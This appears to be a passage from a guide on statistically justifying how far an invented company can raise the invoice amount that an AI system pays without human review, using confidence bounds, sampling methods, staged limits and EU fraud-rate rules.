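The main assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) calls this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases, including the next one, would make no statistical difference. The condition can fail when, for instance, the company buys another business or the vendor replaces the model. Fraudsters also break it by deliberately sending more of whatever gets through. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that don't meet the condition, but no formula can allow for a fraud that nobody has seen yet. The company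 should recalculate the cut-off after any known change and shouldn't treat the guarantee as protection against fraud.

### Testing the cut-off and the reviewers together

A company can meet its target for automatic payments and still make too many mistakes if reviewers miss the errors sent to them. *READY or Not*, which presents a framework called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, measures the system and its reviewers together. The framework comes from researchers at Scale AI, an AI company, and defines reliability as the share of all cases that end correctly:

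reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × success of reviewed cases

With the 2% cut-off, the invented company's system pays 780 of 1,000 invoices and gets 776 right. The other 220 include six the system got wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors and leave the correct invoices alone, about 219 of the 220 end up correct, and overall reliability is 99.5%. If they catch only 40%, reliability falls to 99.2%.

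The researchers tested the framework on 750 clinical audits, not on payments. In one audit, an AI agent had to read a patient's records and decide whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave one of four verdicts and a confidence percentage, and audits below the confidence cut-off counted as going to a clinician. Each of the sixteen AI systems did all 750 audits.

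The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375, one for choosing the cut-off and one for testing it. On the first half, the cut-off had to reach the reliability target plus a margin of five percentage points. It qualified only if the lower confidence bound on the system's reliability in the second half met the target. Over a range of targets, 95% of the cut-offs chosen with the margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

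Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review to qualify at a target of 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence, first half | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Share of cases reviewed, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Reliability with review, second half | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter less review because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a buyer can't infer one from the other. The AUROCs ranged from 0.563 to 0.711, no better than in the invoice tests, even though several of the models were newer.

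The share of cases reviewed at a single target is a noisy measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better ranking, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Qwen's confidence took only certain values, and the nearest cut-off that met the target was much more reliable than required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few different percentages that the only cut-off that met the target sent every case to a person. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 looks more solid, because at a target of 80% it needed review on 41.6% of cases, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.4.

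The reviewers are the weakest part of the evidence. No clinician reviewed the cases for this test, and the researchers simply assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end correctly. They then repeated the analysis with other assumptions:

| Assumed success of reviewed cases | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 | Average, all systems and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
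| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

Lowering the assumed reviewer success rate from 90% to 80% raises the share of cases sent for review by almost 30 percentage points for GPT-5.4, because each reviewed case then contributes less to reliability. The framework also calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which a frozen cut-off would still qualify, which was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A company could compare such a figure with its own reviewers' results. Reviewers may do worse on the cases they receive than on average ones, since the cut-off selects the hard ones.

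The researchers tried a simple rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review, whatever its confidence, and applied the cut-off only to the rest. They expected this to waste reviews, but it needed slightly fewer on average across all systems and targets, 48.9% against 53.0%. A finance department should test obvious rules like this, such as reviewing every invoice without a purchase order, before it pays for a sophisticated score.

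A company can apply the clinical test's procedure to payments but not its percentages, since a reliability of 76% would be disastrous there. It would also need to weight mistakes by dollar amount. The clinical test counted every failure equally, so copying it exactly would give a $40 mistake the same weight as a $40,000 one.

### Combining risk and amount

The hypothetical company can account for both an invoice's amount and its chance of error by multiplying them. If the result is more than $20, a review is worth its $8 cost.

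A risk cut-off helps most with invoices between $500 and $2,000, where the break-even rule alone wasn't enough to decide whether to review. There are 2,500 of these invoices a month, averaging $1,000. Suppose a good score places 76% of the errors among the 500 invoices it ranks riskiest, while a useless score places only 20% there.

| What people review | Cost of review | Net gain at 1% errors | Net gain at 3% errors |
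|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All 2,500 | $20,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| Riskiest 500, good score | $4,000 | $3,600 | $18,800 |
| Riskiest 500, useless score | $4,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 |

If the risk score predicts errors well, reviewing the riskiest fifth of items is better than reviewing all or none of them, whichever error rate is right. But the company would just be paying to review a random sample if the score didn't predict errors at all.

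However good the score is, the company should keep a dollar ceiling above which a person reviews every invoice. The break-even cut-off for a $40,000 invoice is 0.05%, or one error in 2,000. Each month the company receives 300 invoices above $10,000, so it would take almost seven months to see 2,000 of them, and at a 0.05% error rate it would expect only one error among them. It therefore has no practical way to check whether a score that low is accurate.

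It also has little to gain. A perfect score could save at most the $2,400 a month that reviewing all 300 costs, while wrongly paying one $40,000 invoice would lose $20,000 on average.

The risk score can also be wrong in the same cases as the decision it is supposed to check. If the system misreads a total, a score based on the same reading may be just as wrong, and a fraudster can make an invoice look safe by copying a familiar supplier's layout and a real order number. A dollar limit caps the loss on a single invoice even when the score is wrong, whereas a low score alone would release any amount.

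The software that enforces the limits should check the payee rules, the ceiling and the cumulative cap first and the score last. The score can then send more invoices to a person but can't release one that another rule has stopped. An invoice with no score should also go to a person. In the clinical test, eight of the 12,000 runs had no stated confidence, and the researchers put those first in line for review.

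The invented company's ceiling is its $500 limit for now, so people still review every invoice between $500 and $2,000. The company can record a risk score for each of these invoices without acting on it. After a few months, the reviewers' corrections will show whether errors were concentrated among the invoices with the highest scores.

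## How much evidence a higher limit needs

With the invented company's other inputs, a $2,000 limit breaks even at an error rate of 1%. The shadow-mode trial found 10 wrong decisions in 1,000, which is exactly 1%, but the system's true error rate could be higher, so this result alone may not justify raising the limit from $500 to $2,000. A system with a true error rate of 1.5% would make 10 or fewer errors in about 12% of 1,000-invoice samples.

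The company should therefore compare the upper confidence bound on the error rate with the 1% target. This bound is the highest error rate at which a sample would still have this few errors 5% of the time. For 10 errors in 1,000 invoices, the bound is 1.7%. At that rate, the break-even limit is only about $1,180.

The 95% confidence applies to the test, not to this particular system. If the company tested many systems with true error rates above 1%, it would wrongly approve at most 5% of them.

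A spreadsheet can calculate the bound with BETA.INV(0.95, errors + 1, invoices − errors). This is the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes this interval as exact but conservative. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, works badly when errors are rare. After a test with no errors, it gives a bound of 0%, even if the company tested only five invoices. The Wald interval was among the least accurate methods in Anglin's simulations.

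### How many invoices to test

The calculation is simplest when the test finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent invoices all turn out correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the sample size:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The upper bound after n clean cases is about 3 ÷ n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen. After 100 operations without a given complication, a surgeon can claim only that the risk is below about 3%.

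Any error in the test raises the number of invoices the company needs:

| Errors found | Invoices needed to show at most 3% | Invoices needed to show at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 157 | 473 |
| 2 | 208 | 628 |
| 3 | 257 | 773 |

Many tests of AI systems are much smaller. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that a common recommendation is to test 10 to 50 varied cases. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but 50 cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 6%, and 10 show only that it is below about 26%.

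A small test also fails many good systems. The next table gives the chance of passing a test for a 1% target, depending on how good the system really is.

| Test | True error rate 0.5% | True error rate 0.2% | True error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 invoices, no errors allowed | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 invoices, one error allowed | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 invoices, two errors allowed | 39% | 87% | 97% |

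A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the target, would still fail even the largest of these tests 61% of the time. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* that the number of expert evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the target, so halving the margin requires about four times as many evaluations. To give the system an 80% chance of passing, the invented company would need to check about 1,950 invoices if the true error rate were 0.5%, and about 9,000 if it were 0.75%. A system exactly at the target would almost always fail, no matter how many invoices the company checked.

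When a system fails its test, the system may be bad or the test may be too small. In Cho and Sun's study of financial question answering, one AI model wrote answers from company reports, another scored them, and a rule decided which answers to release without human review. As experts checked more answers, the share that the rule could release rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with no change to either model. The error rate was about 1.2%, against a tolerance of 5%. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% tolerance or released at most 1.3% of answers.

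Cho and Sun also prove that running the system on more unchecked cases cannot replace expert judgments. If the invented company's system processes another 10,000 invoices and nobody checks the results, the bound does not change.

Testing several limits at once also requires more evidence. If the company tests $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000 and adopts the highest that passes, its chance of approving at least one bad limit could be as high as 15%. It could divide the 5% risk among the three tests, but each test would then need 408 clean invoices instead of 299 to show an error rate of at most 1%. Or it could choose one limit first and test it on separate invoices, as *READY or Not* recommends.

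### Evidence from the invoices the company wants to open

A clean record below $500 is weak evidence about invoices between $500 and $2,000, because small and large invoices are often for different things. The small ones might be mostly subscriptions, courier charges and office supplies, where the amount is the same every month or matches a price list. The larger ones are more likely to include contract work, part deliveries and deposits, where the system has to decide whether the supplier has earned the money yet. Fraudsters also have more to gain from forging larger invoices.

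Combining the two groups can hide the difference in their error rates. Suppose the company tests 1,000 small invoices and finds one error, then tests 200 larger ones and finds four. The combined sample has five errors in 1,200 invoices, with an upper bound of 0.9%, which meets the 1% target. But the larger invoices alone have an error rate of 2%, with an upper bound of 4.5%. The company would be raising the limit because of results on small invoices, which the system already pays.

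The sample should therefore come entirely from invoices between $500 and $2,000, and the company should collect it while people still review them. An error during the test then does little harm, because a reviewer can stop the payment. Once the company raises the limit, fewer people will check these invoices, and the company may never find some errors.

About 119 such invoices arrive each working day, so the company could collect 299 in less than three days. It would do better to pick them at random over at least a month, so that the sample includes month-end invoices and those from suppliers who bill only once a month.

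Blind double review costs $16 per invoice, so testing 299 invoices costs $4,784 and testing 1,950 costs $31,200. If the true error rate is 0.5%, raising the limit would save the company about $15,000 a month, so even the larger test would pay for itself in just over two months. A company with a tenth as many invoices would need the same sample size but save only $1,500 a month, and it might reasonably decide to keep the $500 limit.

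### Why many invoices from one supplier count for less

The formulas above assume that each invoice is an independent test. Invoices from the same supplier usually aren't, because they share a layout, a tax treatment and a way of describing the goods. If the system reads one correctly, it will probably read the next one correctly too.

Anglin describes a standard correction for text samples in which several texts come from the same person. Applied to invoices, it is:

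effective sample size = number of invoices ÷ (1 + ρ × (B − 1))

B is the number of invoices per supplier, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same supplier. If ρ is 0, results for the same supplier are no more alike than results for different suppliers. If ρ is 1, the system gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong, so each supplier counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about groups of related test questions.

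Suppose the company tests 300 invoices from 20 suppliers, 15 from each, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 0.1 × 14, or 2.4, so the 300 invoices provide as much evidence as about 125 independent ones. If all 300 are correct, the upper bound is 2.4% instead of 1%.

Testing more invoices from the same suppliers helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.1, invoices from 20 suppliers can't provide more evidence than 200 independent invoices, even if the company tests a million, so it can't show that the error rate is below 1.5%. Testing 420 invoices from 84 suppliers, five from each, provides as much evidence as testing 300 independent ones.

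Clustering can also explain why a cautious company would start with an upper bound of 3% after observing 1%. If its 1,000 shadow-mode invoices had come from only 25 suppliers, they would provide about as much evidence as 204 independent invoices, and the upper bound would rise from 1.7% to about 3%.

The correction is approximate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against treating an effective sample size as exact in a formula meant for independent trials. Anglin found that accurate intervals also require an adjustment for the small number of groups. A company that has seen no errors can't estimate the correlation from its own results, so it has to use a figure from an earlier trial or try several values. The safest solution is to test only a few invoices from each of many suppliers.

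If nobody knows how strongly the tests are correlated, a long clean record can be ambiguous. It could mean that the system is excellent, or that it is slightly worse than required and the tests are too similar to reveal it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, with weak prior evidence, a very cautious assessor may therefore become less confident as successes accumulate.

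### Sampling by dollar

A sample that gives every invoice the same chance of selection will include many $600 invoices and few $1,900 ones, although an error on a larger invoice usually costs more. Auditors often use monetary unit sampling instead, which selects individual dollars. For the 2,500 invoices in the band, worth $2.5 million a month, it works like this:

1. List the invoices one after another, so that every dollar has a number from 1 to 2.5 million.
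2. Divide the total by the number of dollars to sample. For 100 dollars, the interval is $25,000.
3. Pick a random starting point within the first $25,000, then select every 25,000th dollar after it.
4. Check the whole of each invoice that contains a selected dollar.

A $2,000 invoice has an 8% chance of selection and a $500 invoice has a 2% chance. If all 100 selected invoices are correct, the zero-error rule puts the upper bound on wrong payments at 3% of the dollars, or about $75,000 a month. *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, in the manual for the audit software HighBond, likewise has users calculate an allowance for sampling risk even when they find no errors.

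An upper bound of 3% on the error rate isn't low enough to justify ending review of the invoices in this band, because review still saves money at that rate. If 300 sampled dollars were all free of errors, the bound would fall to 1%, or $25,000 a month.

Auditors can also weight each error by the share of the invoice that is wrong, instead of counting a small overstatement the same as a forgery. If one of the 100 invoices were overstated by 10%, a common formula would raise the bound from $75,000 to about $79,000. If the whole invoice were a forgery, the bound would be about $119,000.

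According to HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, the method suits data with few errors, more overstatements than understatements, and no zero-dollar items. It is therefore good at finding overpayments but poor at finding amounts that are too low. If the system reads a $1,900 invoice as $190 and the company samples from the system's figures, the invoice is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be. The company should sample from amounts that people have confirmed, and test for underpayments separately.

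Neither kind of sample protects against reviewers' mistakes. *AS 2315*, from the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), distinguishes sampling risk, which arises because the auditor didn't test everything, from nonsampling risk, which has other causes. A bound of 1% covers only sampling risk. If both blind reviewers accept a forged invoice, the company will count it as correct and the bound will be too low.

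### Why stopping at the first good result is misleading

Suppose the company doesn't choose a sample size in advance. Staff look at the running total every day, and the finance chief raises the limit as soon as the upper bound reaches 1%. A bad system could pass by luck on any of those days, so checking more often makes it more likely that the limit is raised by mistake.

The table below shows how quickly the risk grows for a system with a true error rate of exactly 1%. Such a system should pass no more than about 5% of the time. The figures are for staff who check the total after every invoice, and daily checks would make them somewhat lower.

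| Invoices tested | Errors allowed at that point | Chance that the system has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 11.8% |

If the company recalculates the bound as invoices come in and stops as soon as it passes, the chance of a wrong approval more than doubles within eight working days. If it continues long enough, it is certain to pass, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes as "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The simplest remedy is to choose the sample size first and calculate the bound once. If the company planned for 299 invoices and found one error, it can't add 174 more and claim to have passed the 473-invoice test.

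Sequential methods let the company look early without this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald published one in 1945. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), it needs far fewer cases on average than a fixed sample, but the stopping rule must be set in advance. Newer methods keep their guarantee no matter when the company stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes them as a bet against the claim the tester hopes to disprove.

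For the invented company, that claim would be "the error rate is at least 1%". The company starts with an imaginary $1. Each correct decision increases the money by 0.76%, and each wrong one divides it by four. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the company breaks even on average, because the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0076 + 0.01 × 0.25, or about 1. If the true rate is higher, it loses money on average. In both cases, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore check its total after every invoice and stop when it reaches $20, with the same 5% risk of a wrong approval.

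The company needs more evidence if it wants the option to stop early. It needs 397 correct decisions in a row instead of 299, or 582 invoices instead of 473 if one is wrong. The extra checking seems worthwhile where managers will look at the results anyway.

These methods can also work when cases aren't independent. The version in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes an assumption only about the average result of the next case, given the earlier ones. Many suppliers are still needed, because a valid test of 20 suppliers gives no information about the others.

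*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines sequential testing with sampling by dollar. It adapts the idea from election audits, in which officials check ballots by hand until they have enough evidence about the result. In the financial version, an auditor repeatedly picks an unchecked transaction, with larger ones more likely to be picked, and finds what share of its value is wrong. After each check, the method updates a range for the share of all the money that is wrong, and the auditor stops when the range is narrow enough.

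Two bounds narrow the range further. The total amount wrong is at least what the auditor has already found, and at most that amount plus the value of everything still unchecked. These bounds are very useful when a few large transactions make up most of the money, because each one the auditor checks removes a lot of uncertainty.

An AI system's risk scores can reduce the number of transactions an auditor has to check. If the auditor knows the scores are accurate, they can help determine which transactions to check. If their accuracy is unknown, the auditor still samples in proportion to dollar value and uses the scores only to reduce random variation in the estimate. The method gives useless scores less and less weight, and the statistical guarantee holds whether or not the scores are accurate. Scores that aren't reliable enough to release payments could therefore still reduce the number of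 checks.

In simulations, Shekhar and colleagues found that sampling transactions in proportion to their dollar value required fewer checks than giving every transaction the same chance of selection, and that accurate scores reduced the number further. But the worst simulated transactions were 40–50% misstated, far more than an invoice system should produce across a whole group of invoices, so the reduction in checks could be quite different for an account with very few errors.

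### How much future work a clean past supports

A finance chief may care less about the error rate than about whether the next few months will pass without a serious fault. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) study this question for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They calculate how much further a fleet can drive at an acceptable risk, given how far it has driven without a mishap.

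Their method starts with an estimate, made before the system begins work, of the probability that it has no relevant fault at all. It then assumes the worst about the remaining probability, which is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. For 95% confidence that no mishap will occur, the results are:

| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Future operation supported, as a multiple of the clean past |
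|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

Suppose the invented company runs a pilot of 1,000 small invoices a month, and the system pays the first 3,000 without a serious fault. If the company was 90% confident at the start, it can now be 95% confident that the next 9,000 will also be free of serious faults. Those 9,000 would take nine months at the pilot's pace, but only six weeks if the system starts paying all 6,000 small invoices a month. If they also pass without a serious fault, the clean record grows to 12,000 invoices and supports the same confidence about the next 36,000, which would take six months at the new pace.

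Bishop and colleagues find the same effect in a growing fleet. With an initial confidence of 92%, one clean year supports five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for one that grows at a steady rate.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the system stays the same, mishaps are nearly independent, and future cases resemble past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer driving record to predict safety in winter. For the same reason, a clean record on small invoices supports letting the system pay more invoices of that size, but not larger ones.

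A single mishap also wipes out all the confidence, so the company can't define a mishap as any wrong payment. Even a system with an error rate of 0.1% would have only about a 5% chance of paying 3,000 invoices without an error. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning about confidence to systems that have failed occasionally. Confidence in those systems also falls as the required period of future operation gets longer.

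The initial confidence is the hardest part to defend. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could credibly claim a substantial chance that a complex system based on machine learning has no faults. They think such a claim is more plausible for a simple safety monitor that watches the system and stops it. A finance department could do the same by defining the mishap as a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier file. Ordinary software can check every payment for that, and a company that has tested it thoroughly might reasonably be 90% confident that it has no faults. The company would have no comparable basis for saying that a language model will never misread a contract.

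### What sampling cannot show

Some faults are too rare for any practical test. Suppose a fault would send a whole day's payments to thieves, and the company would accept it at most once in ten years, or once in 1.2 million invoices. By the zero-error rule, showing that the fault is this rare would take 3.6 million clean invoices, or 30 years' worth. Kaur calculates a similar limit for tests of harmful AI outputs. If a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds of that rate compared with a rate half as high. For faults this rare, the company has to rely on the cumulative cap and the payee checks.

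A random sample also contains little fraud. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, a sample of 299 will probably contain none, and a sample of 1,950 will contain about two. The company could pass its test without learning whether the system recognizes a forgery.

Deliberate attacks by a skilled tester provide much better evidence than passive tests. Kaur gives an illustrative case in which a tester succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. Passive tests would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if the harm rates being compared were 0.1% and 0.05%. An attack that succeeds equally often against weak and strong systems provides no evidence, so the company needs a tester whose attacks succeed more often against weak ones.

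Even a good tester can only try attacks somebody has thought of. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns more generally that passing an offline test doesn't imply safe behaviour under a real workload or on tasks the test left out.

The bound also applies only to the version of the system that the company tested. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over to a changed system when there is good reason to believe the change improved it. A vendor's higher average score is weak evidence of improvement, because a new model can be better overall but worse at spotting duplicates. Unless the company has stronger evidence about its own invoices, it should restart its count from zero when the model changes.

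## Raising the limit in stages

A test on invoices that people still review can't show everything that will happen when they stop reviewing them. The system's decisions will start to change the ledger it works from, and fraudsters will have a reason to probe the system. The invented company therefore raises the limit in stages. Each stage has an entry test, a minimum duration, a daily cap and a fallback, the earlier stage the company returns to if results worsen.

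| Stage | What people check before payment | Entry test | Minimum duration | Daily cap | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Everything, as before | A replay of old invoices, and proof that the agent cannot pay | One month, plus the wait for supplier statements | $0 | Staff carry on as before |
| Up to $500, full checks | Every payment | Upper bound of at most 3% on small invoices in shadow mode | One month | $60,000 | Shadow mode |
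| Up to $500, sampled checks | A random 10% | At most 10 errors in a blind double review of 600 payments | Three months | $60,000 | Full checks |
| Up to $2,000 | Every payment above $500 for the first month, then a random 10% | At most 12 errors in 1,950 invoices between $500 and $2,000, and a drill in which staff find a planted fault within two thirds of a day | Three months before any further raise | $180,000 | $500 with sampled checks |

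A critical error in any of these tests, such as a payment to a thief's account, also stops the raise until the company finds and fixes the cause.

The shadow-mode trial passes the first numerical test. About 600 of its 1,000 invoices were for $500 or less. If all nine of the smaller errors were among those, the error rate was 1.5%, with an upper bound of 2.6%. The company set its standard at 3% because a $500 limit roughly breaks even at that error rate, counting the 80 minutes staff spend correcting each error.

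During full checks, the system puts the invoices it approves in the payment file, and staff check each one during the cancel window before the file goes to the bank, so processing isn't yet automatic. Unlike in shadow mode, the system's approvals take effect, so the company can see how the system handles duplicates when its own earlier decisions are in the ledger. The company also learns whether the limit and the cap work before it depends on them.

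Reviewers doing these checks can see the system's decisions, and they catch only about 80% of its errors. If they cancel 60 of the month's 6,000 payments, the true number of errors is probably nearer 75. The test for the next stage therefore uses blind double review. A system with a 1% error rate will pass this test about 96% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate will pass about 3% of the time.

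A month of full checks costs $48,000, as much as reviewing the small invoices without any AI. Checking a random 10% costs $4,800. Switching from full checks to the 10% sample saves the company about $39,000 a month at a 1% error rate and $30,000 at 3%, after subtracting the cost of the additional errors, so managers will want to leave the full-check stage early.

The minimum durations prevent that. About 286 small invoices arrive each day, so the company could collect its 600 in just over two days, but without covering a month-end or any supplier statements. Three months of sampled checks should include a quarter-end and at least two rounds of statements. During those months, people still review every invoice above $500, so the company can collect the 1,950 it needs for the last test. A company with a tenth as many invoices would take more than seven months to collect that many.

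A fallback also needs staff, because returning from sampled checks to full checks adds 5,400 reviews a month. These take 720 hours, more than four full-time jobs. If the company has already moved the reviewers to other work, the invoices will wait in a queue. With 30-day payment terms, it can tolerate a queue for a week or two, but it should know where the extra reviewers will come from before it starts the stage.

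### How large a step should be

The largest step is from $500 to $2,000, which quadruples the limit and triples the amount the system pays each day. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,500 invoices between $500 and $2,000 are for less than $1,000 and average $700. The company can then compare raising the limit to $1,000 with raising it to $2,000.

| New limit | Paid automatically each day | Time allowed to detect a fault | Monthly gain at 1% errors | Monthly gain at 3% errors |
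|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $107,000 | 1.1 days | $7,800 | −$600 |
| $2,000 | $176,000 | 0.7 days | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

The smaller step brings in 78% of the gain at a 1% error rate and loses almost nothing if the rate turns out to be 3%. It also gives staff more time to notice a fault before losses exceed the $60,000 the company will accept. Holding the limit at $1,000 for a month or two looks well worthwhile. This stage doesn't need a separate test if the 1,950 invoices already cover the whole band.

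Raising the limit slightly can greatly increase exposure if many invoices are just above the old limit. The company should therefore measure each increase by how much more money the system will pay each day without review.

The staged increases stop at $2,000, at least for now. At a 1% error rate, reviewing invoices between $2,000 and $10,000 prevents twice as much loss as it costs. Raising the limit further would save money only if the error rate in that range were below about 0.5%, and even with no errors, it would save the company at most $9,600 a month.

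### Why to change one thing at a time

Besides raising the limit, a company can also check a smaller share of payments, admit new kinds of invoices or suppliers, or let the system run more hours a day. If it raises the limit and halves the checks in the same week, and errors then double, it won't know which change to reverse. With fewer checks, the company could also find fewer errors while the true error rate rises.

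When the company raises the limit to $2,000, it continues to check every payment above $500 for the first month, so that the limit and the checking don't change at the same time. A new model or rewritten instructions should wait for a quiet period, and the company should test them at the current limit before considering a higher one.

The cap is an exception because it has to rise with the limit. A cap of $180,000 keeps the worst loss at $60,000 only if staff find faults three times as fast as before. The company can speed up monitoring first and run it that way for a month at the old limit.

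### A European limit that depends on a fraud record

European payment law already uses a limit that firms can earn and lose, though it applies to customer authentication rather than review of AI decisions. Banks and other payment providers must normally use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of evidence of a customer's identity: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a provider skip this step for online payments that it judges low-risk, up to a maximum amount that depends on the provider's fraud rate.

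The annex to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* sets the rates:

| Largest payment without authentication | Highest fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Multiplying each card limit by its fraud rate gives 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents. Under the break-even rule this product stays constant, so the first two limits look roughly consistent with the rule, while the €500 limit is about three times as strict.

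The provider's fraud rate determines the limit on the payment amount, but the provider must also give each payment a risk score and check it in real time for six warning signs, including unusual spending, malware, a known fraud pattern and a payee in a high-risk location. A €40 payment that shows one of these signs still needs authentication.

### How providers calculate the rate

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorized or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type. Under Article 19, *Calculation of fraud rates*, the fraud counts in full even if the provider recovers the money, so recoveries can't make weak controls look effective. The total includes payments made with and without customer authentication.

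The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that answers questions on the rules, has clarified how providers should calculate their fraud rates. Its *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* rules out calculating a separate rate for each band of amounts. A provider with a rate of 0.10% across all its remote card payments can therefore skip authentication only up to €100, however little fraud it has among larger payments. The regulation calls for a "rolling quarterly" calculation, which the EBA's *Transaction Risk Analysis (TRA) exemption* interprets as one calculation per calendar quarter.

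According to the EBA, fraud discovered late counts toward the quarter of the payment, so the provider has to reassess the rate for that quarter. The invented company should likewise reassess its earlier rate when a supplier's statement shows an overpayment from March. Otherwise, recent months will look better than they were.

A single fraud rate for all payments can hide a high rate among those that skip authentication. Suppose a provider skips authentication on a fifth of its payments by value, and 0.25% of that money goes to fraudsters, compared with 0.01% of the rest. Its overall fraud rate is 0.058%, which qualifies it for the €250 limit, although the rate among payments that skip authentication is more than four times the reference rate. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so supervisors can find the difference, but the limit is still based on the overall rate.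 A company that sets its own review threshold should use the error rate for the invoices it wants to stop reviewing.

The rule also compares the measured rate with the limit without using an upper confidence bound. That is reasonable for a bank with millions of payments a quarter. But the invented company has only about 18,000 small invoices a quarter. A rate of 0.01% by count would mean about two errors, so one more or one fewer could change the result.

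### Losing the higher limit and getting it back

Article 20, *Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis*, requires a provider to tell its supervisor immediately when the rate first exceeds the reference rate, and to describe how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption in that range of amounts. It can resume using the exemption after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified the supervisor and supplied the evidence.

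For an invented card provider that starts with the €250 limit, a bad year might look like this:

| Quarter | Fraud rate | Limit afterwards | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05% | €250 | Nothing |
| Second | 0.07% | €250 | Report the breach and its planned measures |
| Third | 0.08% | €100 | Stop skipping authentication above €100 |
| Fourth | 0.06% | €250 | Notify the supervisor and show that the rate has recovered |

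This is a good design to copy because the provider loses only the range it no longer qualifies for, and each step down has a numerical threshold, so nobody has to argue about whether the results are bad enough.

Its timing works less well for a review threshold. At a 3% error rate, the invented company loses $10,000 a month by not reviewing invoices between $500 and $2,000. Waiting for two bad quarters would cost $60,000, so the company needs triggers that work much faster.

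While the provider is barred from the range above €100, customers authenticate those payments again, which is likely to reduce fraud. A good quarter under the return rule therefore shows that authentication works, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the provider stopped asking for it. Invoice payments will likewise look clean while people review every one. After a fallback, the company should record what the system would have decided by itself and base any return to the higher limit on those decisions.

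The regulation requires a yearly audit of the provider's method, risk model and fraud rates. An external auditor must do the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. The invented company could ask someone outside accounts payable to recalculate its error rate each year from the original records, since the staff who report the rate may also benefit from the higher limit.

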